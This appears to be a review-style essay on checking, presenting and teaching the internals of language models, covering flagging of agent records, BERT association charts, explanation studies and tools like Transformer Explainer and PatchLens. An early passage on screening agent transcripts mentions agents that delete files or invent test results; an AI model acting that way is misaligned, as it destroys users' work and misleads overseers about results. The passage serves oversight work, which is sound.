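A language model can read records much faster than a person, but its results need checking. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records contain a certain fault, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It flags 18 faulty records and 49 sound ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. At ten minutes per record, a person could still check the 67 flagged records in about 11 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000.

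The two faulty records that the model missed are harder to find. A random sample of 50 of the 933 unflagged records would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time. A developer who needs to catch nearly every case would do better to accept more false alarms and have the model flag more records.

Searching by description also requires someone to think of the problem first, a weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found in concept scores. A developer who searches for agents that delete files will not find one that invents test results. Grouping records by what the agents did can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to search for, but the model doing the grouping may describe an odd case as an ordinary one. People should therefore read some complete records, including those of tasks the agent appeared to finish successfully, before writing any searches.

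## Presenting findings about a model to other people

Someone presenting a finding already knows what it is, so they can leave out most of the data, pick examples that make the point, and write on the picture. A debugging tool has to keep a lot of data available, because its users don't know what they will find. Wu recommends annotations that point out examples of a pattern, and text that uses the same layout and colours as the picture. More than five colours usually overwhelm people. Wu's lecture shows how a dataset changed between two versions by overlaying them in one bar chart, so readers don't have to compare two separate charts.

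### Texas and New York in one chart

Wu analyzes two charts from Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive article that Adam Pearce wrote in July 2021. Pearce argues that BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books, also learned associations about places and groups of people.

Pearce compares two sentences to show how a place name affects BERT's predictions. BERT's likeliest endings for "In Texas, they like to buy _." include cattle and horses, but it might give the same answers for any state. For "In New York, they like to buy _.", the likely words include clothes, books and art. Only the place name differs, so it must account for any change in the probabilities.

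The chart draws each word as a point. In the chart code, which Google (2021) released under an open licence, the label for Texas words sits at the top left and the label for New York words at the lower right. That fits a chart with the probability for New York running across and the probability for Texas running up. dzlab (2022), a blog that rebuilt the chart with a smaller BERT, plots the words this way on logarithmic scales. A word's distance from the diagonal then depends on

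log p(word | Texas) − log p(word | New York) = log [p(word | Texas) / p(word | New York)]

A word that rises from 0.5% to 2% lies as far from the diagonal as one that rises from 0.01% to 0.04%. This makes the contrast easy to see, but a word that BERT would almost never choose stands out as much as a likely one. To tell them apart, the reader has to check how far along the diagonal each word lies.

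The labels state the finding, so most readers don't have to do that work. The first reads "BERT associates these potential purchases more with Texas than New York", and the second completes the sentence for the opposite corner. Each label has its own colour, and the code can print words in the article in the same colours. BERT associates oil, cotton and land more with Texas, and pictures and perfume more with New York, according to the code's description for readers who can't see the chart.

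BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, and the code sets the number of words for this chart at 30. That is enough to convey the message, but dzlab takes the 200 most likely words for each sentence and plots only those on both lists. This leaves out words that are likely for Texas and very unlikely for New York, which would be among the strongest contrasts.

Readers can also edit the sentences or pick a ready-made comparison, such as Ireland with Australia, the coast with the plains, or Narnia with Gotham. This lets them check whether the pattern holds for places they know, which they couldn't do with a printed chart. It is less clear whether they learn much from this, since *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) found declines on the language-model topic in an experiment with interactive articles.

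Wu's other example is a line chart in Pearce's appendix that shows a trend. Pearce puts a year in front of sentences about men and women and charts how the differences between BERT's predictions change, with year on one axis and the top words labeled at the side. The differences are smaller for more recent years.

A reader could take this as evidence that BERT has learned the history of employment, so Pearce adds a chart to test this. It plots the difference between "he" and "she" for each occupation in 1908 against the difference in 2018. BERT's differences shrank by about the same amount for every job. The real changes were much less even, and some occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly men to mostly women. Pearce suggests that the mismatch could come from too little training data, the size of the model or the crudeness of the method.

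Some of the article's caveats are easy to miss. BERT predicts that people named Elsie are older than people named Lauren, which is true on average. But "1800", "1900" and "2000" are among its top predictions for the year of birth, because round numbers are common in its training text. Pearce explains this in a footnote, but a short label beside those points would reach more readers.

### When a chosen example passes for a general finding

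The Texas chart is a local view of two prompts, but its label describes what BERT associates with Texas in general. A different wording might produce different purchases. Coscia and Endert (2024), in *KnowledgeVIS*, argue that testing one prompt at a time can miss associations or produce contradictory predictions. Their tool lets users write a sentence with a blank and a list of subjects to insert, then compares BERT's predictions for all the versions at once. It shows them in a heat map, aligned word lists and a scatter plot. Six experts tried it and found associations they hadn't known about.

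Coscia and Endert also show the probability beside each prediction. When they prompted BERT for where you are likely to find a snake, its top prediction was "field", at 6.6%. A presenter who showed only that word would hide the fact that BERT assigned the other 93.4% of the probability to other words.

Whether a model appears biased can depend on the test, as an example in Pearce's article shows. Researchers trained a version of BERT called Zari on extra sentences with the gendered nouns swapped, so that "lady" became "gentleman". Pearce gave Zari the sentence "The doctor performed CPR even though _ knew it was too late", and the same sentence about a nurse. Zari linked "he" and "she" equally to both jobs. A reader who saw only a chart of the pronouns could conclude that the extra training had removed the bias. But Zari still associated Jack, Logan and Andrew more with doctors, and Emily,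 Rachel and Amy more with nurses, because the researchers hadn't swapped names.

Pearce showed both results, but readers of most charts can't tell what the presenter left out. Picking examples at random removes the presenter's influence over which cases appear. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, with a display about university admissions. One version showed 20 of 100 invented applicants, picked at random, with equal numbers for each of four decisions from strong reject to strong accept. Equal groups ensure that readers see every outcome, but could lead them to assume that the outcomes are equally common. A caption with the totals for each decision across all 100 applicants would prevent that.

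A small random sample can easily miss rare failures or a neuron's rare uses. A sample of 20 with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. To show a rare failure, a presenter has to choose the example deliberately, and should say so and give the failure rate beside it.

A claim about how often a model does something should include the number of times it happened and the number of attempts. According to Pearce's article, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, "typically" continued a sentence about two Muslims with violence. "Typically" could mean 55 completions out of 100 or 95, and readers would probably judge the two very differently. The number of comparisons tried also matters, because three striking contrasts are strong evidence if the presenter tried three comparisons but much weaker evidence if the presenter tried 50.

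A baseline would also help with a chart like Pearce's. Some of BERT's 30,000 probabilities will differ between any two sentences, so a scatter plot will always have words in both corners. For comparison, a presenter could plot "In Texas, they like to buy _." against "In Texas, people like to buy _." If the points spread almost as widely as in the comparison with New York, much of the original contrast may reflect BERT's sensitivity to small changes in a sentence.

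### Explanations for people who must decide

Sometimes the audience has to act on a model's output. The display should then lead people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations do this, in experiments with 1,626 people. (Gagan Bansal, who led the study with Wu, is not Hase's co-author.)

Most earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in those studies the AI alone did better than people with the AI's help. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize the AI's mistakes.

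So Bansal and colleagues picked test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

| Task | Cases | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The AI was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually words that LIME picked out, highlighted in the colour of the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was an argument of up to two sentences that a researcher wrote. About 100 people took part in each condition. Participants learned after each case whether they were right. On reviews, they earned a small bonus for every correct answer and a larger one for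 getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by simply following the AI.

On beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for participants working alone and 84% for the AI. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer didn't improve accuracy further (88%). In the other two tasks, explanations also didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

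Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right. People therefore tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall accuracy. For example, the AI wrongly judged one of the book reviews positive and highlighted its most positive sentence. A reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending.

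Book reviews were an exception. Highlighting the words behind a wrong answer raised accuracy on them by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. More participants said they had ignored the AI on book reviews than on the other tasks.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a display meant to reduce blind acceptance. When the AI's confidence was below its median (about 89% for the reviews), the display also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. People agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and a person who doubts a wrong answer may still have to work out the right one.

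Confidence may have been hard to beat because it was already a good warning of mistakes. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 cases with the lowest confidence. This depended on a correction that the participants never saw. RoBERTa's original confidence scores were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often it was right, so the researchers adjusted them using separate data. Showing an uncorrected "95%" for answers that are right 70% of the time could easily do more harm than good.

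Confidence is harder to show for a chatbot's written reply than for a classifier's single decision, because the reply may contain twenty claims. Token probabilities also reflect the choice of words. If a model splits its probability between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra", a display that shades improbable tokens may mark the answer as doubtful even though the model gives other cities almost no probability.

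As in Hase and Bansal's tests, participants' ratings did not reliably show whether the display worked. On the logic questions, 63% of those whose display adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI helpful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence, but the two groups did equally well. Blind acceptance also occurs with newer models, since the highlights in *HoT* made wrong answers harder to catch.

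### Marking problems in a model's reply

A display can also highlight reasons for doubt. For *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) spent a year working with learning engineers, who build teaching software, on a digital textbook that uses a language model. Together they chose 20 measures of possible problems, such as biased or irrelevant content, and grouped them into five scores. The display marks where in a reply each problem occurs. The engineers then compared pairs of replies to decide which prompt produced better ones.

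With the display, the engineers agreed more often about which reply was better, and they noticed risks to learners that they had overlooked before. Agreement is valuable when several people have to apply one standard, but it doesn't show that they chose the better reply, because people who see the same marks may make the same mistake. For example, if the measures miss a subtly wrong explanation of photosynthesis, the unmarked reply could look safe to everyone. Testing this would require replies with known faults, including some that the measures miss. Coscia and colleagues conclude that experts still have to resolve conflicts between the scores, and that the scores can't replace their judgment.

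### Letting people change the input

Bansal and colleagues' participants could read an explanation but couldn't change a review to see what would happen. Cheng and colleagues tested how much being able to change the input helps. They trained a simple model that weights each of an applicant's 15 attributes, such as test scores, and adds them up. Then 199 people each used one of four displays to learn how the model makes admissions decisions.

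The interactive displays let people change an attribute and see the new decision, while the static ones showed fixed applicants. Half the displays also had a bar showing how much each attribute contributed to the total. Participants then answered questions about which attributes mattered and what the model would decide in other cases, much like Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tests.

Both the interactive displays and the bar improved the answers, but only the interactive displays made people feel they understood the model better. The interactive displays took longer to use, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time. Wu thinks the displays helped because people could change one variable at a time or combine several.

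In the study, neither the type of display nor how well people understood the model affected their trust in its decisions. This might disappoint an organization that hopes explanations will make people accept its decisions. But trust should rise only if the model deserves it, and we can't tell from the study whether people's trust was too high or too low to begin with.

The model was also easy to explore because it adds up weights, so raising a test score by ten points always changes the total by the same amount. In a language model, the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it, so a reader who tries a few edits may learn a rule that fails on the next sentence. Interactive displays of language models probably need to suggest varied edits, including some that break the rule a reader is likely to form.

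### A second model that describes the picture

Presenters can also add text that a language model writes about a technical display. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a website that does this for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2. It has a page for each of three analyses:

- **Token scores.** A heat map shows how strongly each input token influenced each generated token. Users can choose gradients, integrated gradients or deletion. The page also finds similar documents in the training data.
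- **Function vectors.** For each of 120 kinds of task, such as naming capitals or translating into German, the program averages the model's last-layer activations over five example prompts. It then measures how closely the activation for the user's prompt points in the same direction as each average, and draws the results as bars, rings and a three-dimensional PCA map.
- **Circuit graphs.** The website uses a small replacement network with 512 features per layer. Users can open single features and small parts of the graph.

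A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of each display with a summary of its main numbers and writes an explanation in plain language. The website then checks the explanation in three steps:

1. The same Qwen model breaks its explanation into separate claims.
2. A program compares claims about numbers with the original data.
3. For more abstract claims, the Qwen model judges whether they are plausible given the data.

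| Page | Claims verified | Share for each type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 181 of 204 | 87% to 92% |
| Function vectors | 150 of 155 | 92% to 100% |
| Circuit graphs | 297 of 308 | 96% to 98% |

In total, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. Eidt and Feldhus describe the scores for circuit graphs as uniformly perfect, but their table shows 11 failed claims.

A pass can also mean less than a reader would expect. One explanation cited a score of 0.32 between a full stop and the word "It" as evidence that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence". The website marked the whole claim as verified because the tokens' scores were above a threshold, although it had not checked the inference about why the model wrote "It". It accepted another statement, about early layers, partly because the statement matched what is generally believed about such layers. Claims about circuit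 features can pass by matching the features' labels, which the Qwen model also wrote.

Eidt and Feldhus limit this circularity with fixed rules and direct comparisons where they can. They also removed the features and paths in their circuit graphs and found that this changed the output much more than removing random ones. This result supports the graphs but doesn't test the sentences written about them. A display could mark "score of 0.32" as checked and leave the inference unmarked.

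Eighteen computer science students, most with little or moderate experience of language models, then tried all three pages for about an hour. They rated the pages for function vectors and circuit graphs significantly higher than the page for token scores. The heat map had the lowest median rating for ease of use (3 out of 5), while the PCA map got 5 out of 5 for clarity. The heat map was confusing even with an explanation beside it, which fits the evidence that people misread highlighted words. Many students also found the main circuit graph overwhelming.

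Eidt and Feldhus conclude that people clearly prefer interactive displays to static ones. But the heat map was interactive too, and the pages showed different data, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the preference was due to interaction and how much to content. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it compared interactive and static versions of the same display.

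The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was not significant (0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the explanations helped less experienced students catch up.

This is weak evidence, mainly because the group had only 18 people. At that size, a correlation has to be above about 0.47 to reach significance, and a study would miss a true correlation of 0.30 about three times out of four. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.67, which includes both no relationship and a strong advantage for experienced users.

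The questions were also too easy to show much of a gap between novices and experts. Novices missed less than half a question out of nine on average, so experts had almost no room to do better. The small differences all favoured the more experienced students. Because everyone saw the explanations, we can't know how large the gap would have been without them. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which could have helped novices as much as the text did.

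To test whether the text helps novices catch up with experts, researchers could give a random half of a larger group the displays without the text and ask everyone harder questions. If it helps, the difference between novices and experts should be smaller in the group that has the text. Some questions should cover explanations that are fluent but wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' study, written arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions made people less accurate, and a well-written but wrong description of a circuit graph could do the same.

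## Teaching how language models work

Unlike someone presenting a finding about a particular model, a teacher usually wants people to understand steps that are the same for every prompt, such as splitting text into tokens or turning scores into probabilities. A teaching display can therefore follow a single prompt, even though its numbers would differ for other prompts.

A teaching display has to leave out most of the computation without giving a false account of it. A simplified account is good enough if it leads to correct answers to the questions a learner will face. "The model predicts one token at a time from the text so far" leaves out attention, layers and nearly everything else, but someone who knows only this can work out that a chatbot with no memory features can't recall yesterday's conversation. The idea that a chatbot looks up answers in a store of facts is just as simple, but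 it wrongly explains why a chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist.

The order of the ideas matters too, because later ones depend on earlier ones. Attention makes little sense to someone who doesn't yet know that each token has a vector. Learners also need a way to go back a step when they get lost.

Finally, learners need something to try, to test whether they have understood. Someone who has just read about temperature can predict how changing it will affect the probabilities, then move a slider to check. Debugging tools offer similar controls, but their users already know what they might want to change.

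### Articles, videos and interactive tools

Illustrated articles and videos probably reach the most people. Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) explains the architecture with drawings and text. A video series on transformers by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel, has more than 7.5 million views, according to Cho and colleagues. In both formats, the author fully controls the order of the material and can address likely misunderstandings in advance, but the learner can't change anything.

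The interactive tools differ mainly in model size, whether the model runs live, and whether learners can enter their own text.

| Resource | Model | Computation | Learner's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and videos | Examples that the author picks | Fixed | No |
| LLM Visualization | nano-gpt, about 85,000 parameters | Live, on a fixed task | No |
| AnimatedLLM | Five open models, including Qwen 3 and GPT-2 | Recorded | No |
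| Transformer Explainer | GPT-2, about 124 million parameters | Live, in the browser | Yes |
| PatchLens | From GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 405B | Live, on remote servers | Yes |

LLM Visualization is a three-dimensional walkthrough by the software engineer Brendan Bycroft, who describes it as covering the algorithm "down to every add & multiply". Each cell in the drawing is a single number, blue for the model's parameters and green for values it computes from the input. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes the model's task as putting six letters into alphabetical order.

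A learner can see at a glance whether the model has sorted a list correctly. But each list has only one correct order, so a model that has learned the task should give nearly all the probability to one letter at each step. The learner therefore sees the arithmetic but not why a chatbot can answer the same question in two different ways. Cho and colleagues, who built a rival tool, also think so much mathematical detail may overwhelm beginners.

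*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents a website for people without a technical background. The website replays recorded runs of Olmo 3, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-2. Text generation and training each have a simple view and a detailed view. The training views compare the model's prediction with the token that comes next in the text, which helps explain where the model's parameters come from. Learners can play, pause and step through the animation, or skip to the next token.

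Because the runs are recorded, the website needs no computing power to run a model, but learners can't try a different word to see what would happen. Teachers can prepare new examples with scripts that Kasner and Dušek supply. The interface and examples come in five languages, so a class can compare how a model splits Czech and English text into tokens. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions with high-school students at outreach events and report generally positive feedback, but they haven't yet tested how much people learn from the website.

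Running a model in the browser lets learners experiment freely, but only with a fairly small model. PatchLens avoids this limit by using remote servers, but it then depends on someone keeping them running. A larger model isn't always better for teaching, since GPT-2 has the same main parts as later models. The greater risk is that GPT-2 writes poorly, and a learner could easily mistake the weaknesses of a small model from 2019 for limits of language models in general.

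### What Transformer Explainer shows and hides

Transformer Explainer draws the model as a flow from the prompt on the left to the next-token probabilities on the right. Each vector is a vertical bar whose height reflects how many numbers it contains. Queries are blue, keys are red, and the attention weights that result from combining them are purple. Cho and colleagues describe the small heat maps inside the vectors as illustrative symbols. Readers don't need exact values from them, so the weaknesses of colour matter little here, although they matter a lot when people read token scores.

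The main view shows one layer and one attention head at a time. The other heads appear as a stack of cards that users can page through. Clicking a component opens its calculation and fades the rest of the model. For attention, users first see the products of queries and keys, then the scaling and the blocking of later tokens, and finally the softmax.

Some parts of the model appear only as small symbols, with dots marking the rescaling steps and lines showing where the running total passes from layer to layer. Machine-learning instructors had advised that such details could overwhelm beginners. This simplification is reasonable for explaining how a prediction comes about, but it would be a poor choice for someone about to learn the logit lens or activation patching, because both methods work on the running total.

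Users can type their own text and change how the program picks the next token. In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities of the top five candidates range from 73% to 2% at a low temperature and from 22% to 19% at a high one. Users can also see on the screen that the order of the candidates stays the same, which is easy to miss in a verbal explanation. Two other controls limit the candidates. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p.

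Cho and colleagues wanted learners to see temperature as a change in probabilities, because people often describe it as a "creativity" setting. Their tool doesn't always teach this, since one participant who praised the sliders still wrote about choosing "how much creativity I want it to have".

In an early comparison, 74% of 145 people preferred the tool to a blog post, but some said they hadn't known what to look at first. Cho and colleagues then added a card that guides users through the tool in a fixed order, over 20 short pages. It starts with the idea that the model writes one token at a time, then follows the data through the model. Each page highlights the part of the drawing it discusses. In the main study, participants rated this card the most helpful feature.

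### A test with 90 beginners

In the main study, published in 2026, Cho and colleagues compared Transformer Explainer with the 3Blue1Brown videos and an illustrated blog post about GPT-2. They removed material irrelevant to the lesson from the videos and blog post. The 90 participants knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn about it. Each studied one resource for up to 45 minutes and then took a seven-question quiz without access to the resource.

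People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about 5.1 of the seven, significantly more than either the blog group or the video group (p = 0.021 for each). The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, slightly below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The video group and the tool's users rated their own understanding about equally, but the video group scored lower on the quiz. One viewer who gave a rating of 4 out of 5 wrote, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can make people feel they understand without helping them remember. A teacher who asked students only whether the lesson was clear would therefore have overrated the video.

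The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who started. Participants had to answer at least two of three easy questions about their resource, such as the range of the temperature slider. The researchers also removed people who rushed through the quiz or spent five minutes or less on the material. Such checks are common in online studies, where some people click through just to get paid. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ. If confused beginners gave up on one resource more often than on another, the people left in that resource's group would be unusually able or persistent.

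Each group also had only 30 people. Studies this small mostly detect large differences, so they often overestimate the significant differences they find. The result is good evidence that the tool helped these learners more than the other two resources did, but weaker evidence of how much more.

The study can't show which part of the tool helped. In written comments, 26 of the 30 users named interactivity as one of its most helpful aspects, but the tool also had a different drawing and its own guided text. Cho and colleagues point out that users scored comparatively low on the feed-forward part of the model, the only topic without its own interactive elements. That supports their view that interaction helps, though the feed-forward part may be harder to understand. Adding an interactive explanation of that part and repeating the quiz would help show which is the case.

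Results from an earlier tool, TransforLearn, provide some support. Lincroft and colleagues report that users of this interactive tutorial about a translation model answered most questions more accurately than readers of a blog tutorial. In this comparison too, the whole lesson differed between the groups, not just its interactivity.

### Interactive articles and the same text as a PDF

*Thinking Like a Scientist* describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of interactivity. The researchers randomly assigned 605 people to an interactive article, a PDF of the same article without the interactive parts, or no tutorial. The articles covered four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, and how datasets represent the world. In the article on language models, by Pearce, readers edit sentences and watch BERT's predictions change.

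Participants answered two questions about their topic before the lesson and two different ones afterwards. The researchers predicted each person's second score from the first score and the type of lesson. On a scale from 0 to 1, PDF readers scored 0.01 lower than readers of the interactive articles (p = 0.64), and people with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower (p = 0.13). Neither difference is statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that either the interaction or the lessons themselves improved scores.

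The paper is more positive than this because it emphasizes the gains within each group. On fairness, for example, the average score of people given the interactive article rose from 0.47 to 0.77. But the average score of people given no tutorial rose more, from 0.39 to 0.75, so most of the gain must have come from something other than the articles. The second pair of questions was probably easier.

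The same problem affects the most discouraging result, that scores on language models fell in all three groups. The researchers suggest that learners may need more guidance on this topic because language models are probabilistic and less intuitive than the other topics. But people with no tutorial also did worse, although their drop was not significant. The questions had also changed, from ones about a model that summarizes scientific papers to ones about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to write a legal brief. If the second test was harder, that would explain the drop without assuming that anyone learned less. The researchers could have ruled this out by reversing the order of the question pairs for half of the participants.

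Also, the questions covered risks, such as outdated or incorrect case law, and sensible precautions, not how a language model works. A reader could learn a lot about the associations in BERT's predictions from Pearce's article and still not know what a lawyer should check. The study is therefore weak evidence against using interactive displays to teach how language models work.

After the interactive article on language models, people's average rating of their own knowledge of AI rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, even though their test scores fell. Because the questions changed, the two trends are hard to compare exactly, but as with the video viewers, people's ratings were a poor guide to their scores.

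### Why beginners couldn't read the logit lens

Lincroft and colleagues wanted to teach people what happens inside a model when it processes their own prompts, which required research methods. They first held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a programming notebook that showed logit-lens results as the usual heat map of layers by token positions.

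Ten of the 13 said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heat maps. They also struggled to connect the two axes to the model. A researcher knows that each row or column follows a vector as the layers update it, but a beginner can't learn this from the picture. Many were surprised that the model makes a prediction after every token in the prompt, because a chatbot shows only its reply. Explaining this took up much of the session.

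Most of the students still found interesting behaviour. They had more trouble deciding what to conclude from it, and one student made more charts than they could look at. Several wanted to change something inside the model to see whether it mattered, which the logit lens alone doesn't allow.

PatchLens keeps the grid and its words but adds several things to connect it to the model:

- Arrows between the cells follow each token's vector from layer to layer.
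- Selecting a cell highlights its row and column, as in a spreadsheet.
- The display also marks the earlier layers and tokens that could have influenced the selected cell, and dims most of the rest.
- Users can hide some of the layers, since the largest available model has 126.
- Activation patching, done by dragging cells between grids, lets learners change something inside the model.

The tool also guides learners towards experiments with readable results. The logit lens is easiest to read when the prompt has one predictable next token, and even an extra space at the end can change the result. Lincroft and colleagues therefore tested all the tutorial's prompts beforehand. An introduction explains how the model differs from ChatGPT or Claude.

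Ten other philosophy students tried the first full version. Nine of them rated it on a standard usability questionnaire, and the average score was 51.9 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68. Two people found the screen crowded, but Lincroft and colleagues kept the dense grid so that learners could see the prediction develop across all the layers. They also added more guidance. In the later comparison, with different people and no instructor, the score was 59.1, still below the benchmark.

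### PatchLens compared with Transformer Explainer

For that comparison, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online with no formal background in AI. They analysed the results of 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. All of them then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. One asked what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The right answer is that the model predicts the "99%" as text, like the rest of the sentence.

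PatchLens users got 7.44 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The tools may be about equally good, or Transformer Explainer may be considerably better, but a large advantage for PatchLens on this test is unlikely. The study was designed to detect a difference of at least 2.2 questions, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't show that the tools teach equally well.

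Part of the gap may come from the wording of one question. All four of its answers referred to the model's "weights", a term that Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in learning about AI.

The exclusions had a larger effect. Lincroft and colleagues removed six of 67 people (9%), mostly for changing their answers to get into the study. The reasons were sensible, but removing these people more than doubled the estimated gap, which is only 0.54 with them included. Cho and colleagues removed 30% of their participants, so their result could also depend heavily on who was left out. Reporting the result with and without the excluded people who finished the quiz would show how much.

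In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Both tools accept any text, but PatchLens needs a prompt before it can show anything, and each of its nine lessons suggests that learners write one. Transformer Explainer starts with a sentence already on the screen, and nearly every prompt its users ran was that sentence with more words added.

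The PatchLens users often reused the form of a question from the tutorial. One lesson has the prompt "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is", which shows that the model has only the information in the prompt. One participant changed it to ask about a favorite kind of pet, and then asked for their mother's name, which they had supposedly given the day before. These are sensible experiments because the learner can predict the result and see why it happens. An empty text box is apparently not enough to get people to experiment, and a few good questions to adapt may help more.

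This seems to conflict with the comments in Cho and colleagues' study, where many participants praised being able to enter their own text. Perhaps they mostly made small changes to the example sentence, or people value the option even if they rarely use it. Records of what participants typed would show which explanation is right.

PatchLens users found their tool slightly less demanding, rating mental effort at a median of 7 out of 10, against 8 for Transformer Explainer. About a third of them mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. In contrast, 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 9% of PatchLens users. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens moves the difficulty from the subject to the interface. That is plausible, but the comments were short, and users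 still working out how to drag a cell may not have got far enough to find the subject difficult.

PatchLens users also rated their own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30), although their scores were lower. The difference in ratings is too small to mean much, but this is the third study in which ratings would have been a poor substitute for a test.

To compare PatchLens fairly with Transformer Explainer, the quiz had to cover material that both tools could teach. It left out skills specific to PatchLens, such as judging whether a word in the grid influenced the answer, or what a patch that changes "Rome" to "Paris" does and doesn't show. The quiz therefore couldn't measure how well PatchLens teaches these skills. A separate test could have learners interpret several new patching results, including some that support only a narrow claim.

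### What the studies compared and tested

The three studies seem to disagree about whether interactive displays help, but they asked different questions.

| Comparison | Questions about the topic | Test before the lesson | Test weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer, a blog post and videos | 7 on the parts of a model and how it writes | No | No |
| Interactive articles, PDFs and no tutorial | 2 on risks and responsible use | Yes, with different questions | No |
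| PatchLens and Transformer Explainer | 13 on how chatbots produce text | No | No |

Only the first comparison produced a clear difference in knowledge, but it also varied the most factors at once. The second varied little besides interactivity, but its questions had little to do with the mechanism. Both tools in the third were interactive, so it can't show whether interactivity helps. Together, the comparisons support using Transformer Explainer over the blog post and videos tested for a first lesson on the parts of a model, but they don't establish that it is better because users can change the input.

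The first and third studies also didn't test people before the lesson, so they can't show how much anyone learned. Of the 61 people in the PatchLens study, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week, so some probably knew a few of the answers already. Random assignment makes a comparison between the tools fair on average, but it doesn't show how many of the 7.44 correct answers came from the lesson.

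All three papers acknowledge that they did not measure whether people remembered the lesson later. This matters especially for the comparison with videos, because people can find a lesson easy and answer questions well a few minutes afterward, but still forget it. Repeating the quiz after a month would be inexpensive, though some online participants would not return.

It is also unclear whether understanding how a model works changes how people use a chatbot, and Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. Clerc and colleagues found that students judged a model's answers more accurately after a two-hour workshop. A teacher who mainly wants students to catch errors should therefore have them practise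 on real answers, some of them wrong, rather than rely on explaining the architecture.

### What learners do with the display

Computer science teachers had a similar debate about animations of algorithms, such as methods for sorting a list. Kehoe, Stasko and Taylor (2001), in *Rethinking the evaluation of algorithm animations as learning aids*, noted that several earlier studies had found smaller benefits than hoped. *Algorithm Visualization* (2010), a review of the field, reports that teachers and students consistently liked the animations, but that some experiments found they improved understanding and others found no significant difference.

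*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) analyzed 24 experiments, more than 40% of which had found no significant effect. It concluded that how students used the technology mattered more than what it showed them. Students watching an animation of a sort can follow each move without working out why it happens, but they have to use the rule if they predict the next step before seeing it.

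These experiments were about conventional algorithms, which are much smaller than a language model and usually follow rules that a student can carry out by hand. A display may matter more for a language model, whose calculations nobody could do on paper. Still, the conclusion is a good reason not to assume that learners who use interactive controls are learning actively. A learner can press "Generate" in Transformer Explainer 20 times without predicting anything, while someone watching a video can pause it and guess what comes next. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, the number of actions readers took was mostly unrelated to how much their scores improved.

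PatchLens users wrote far more prompts of their own and still didn't score higher. Writing prompts may not help much, or it may teach things the 13 questions didn't cover.

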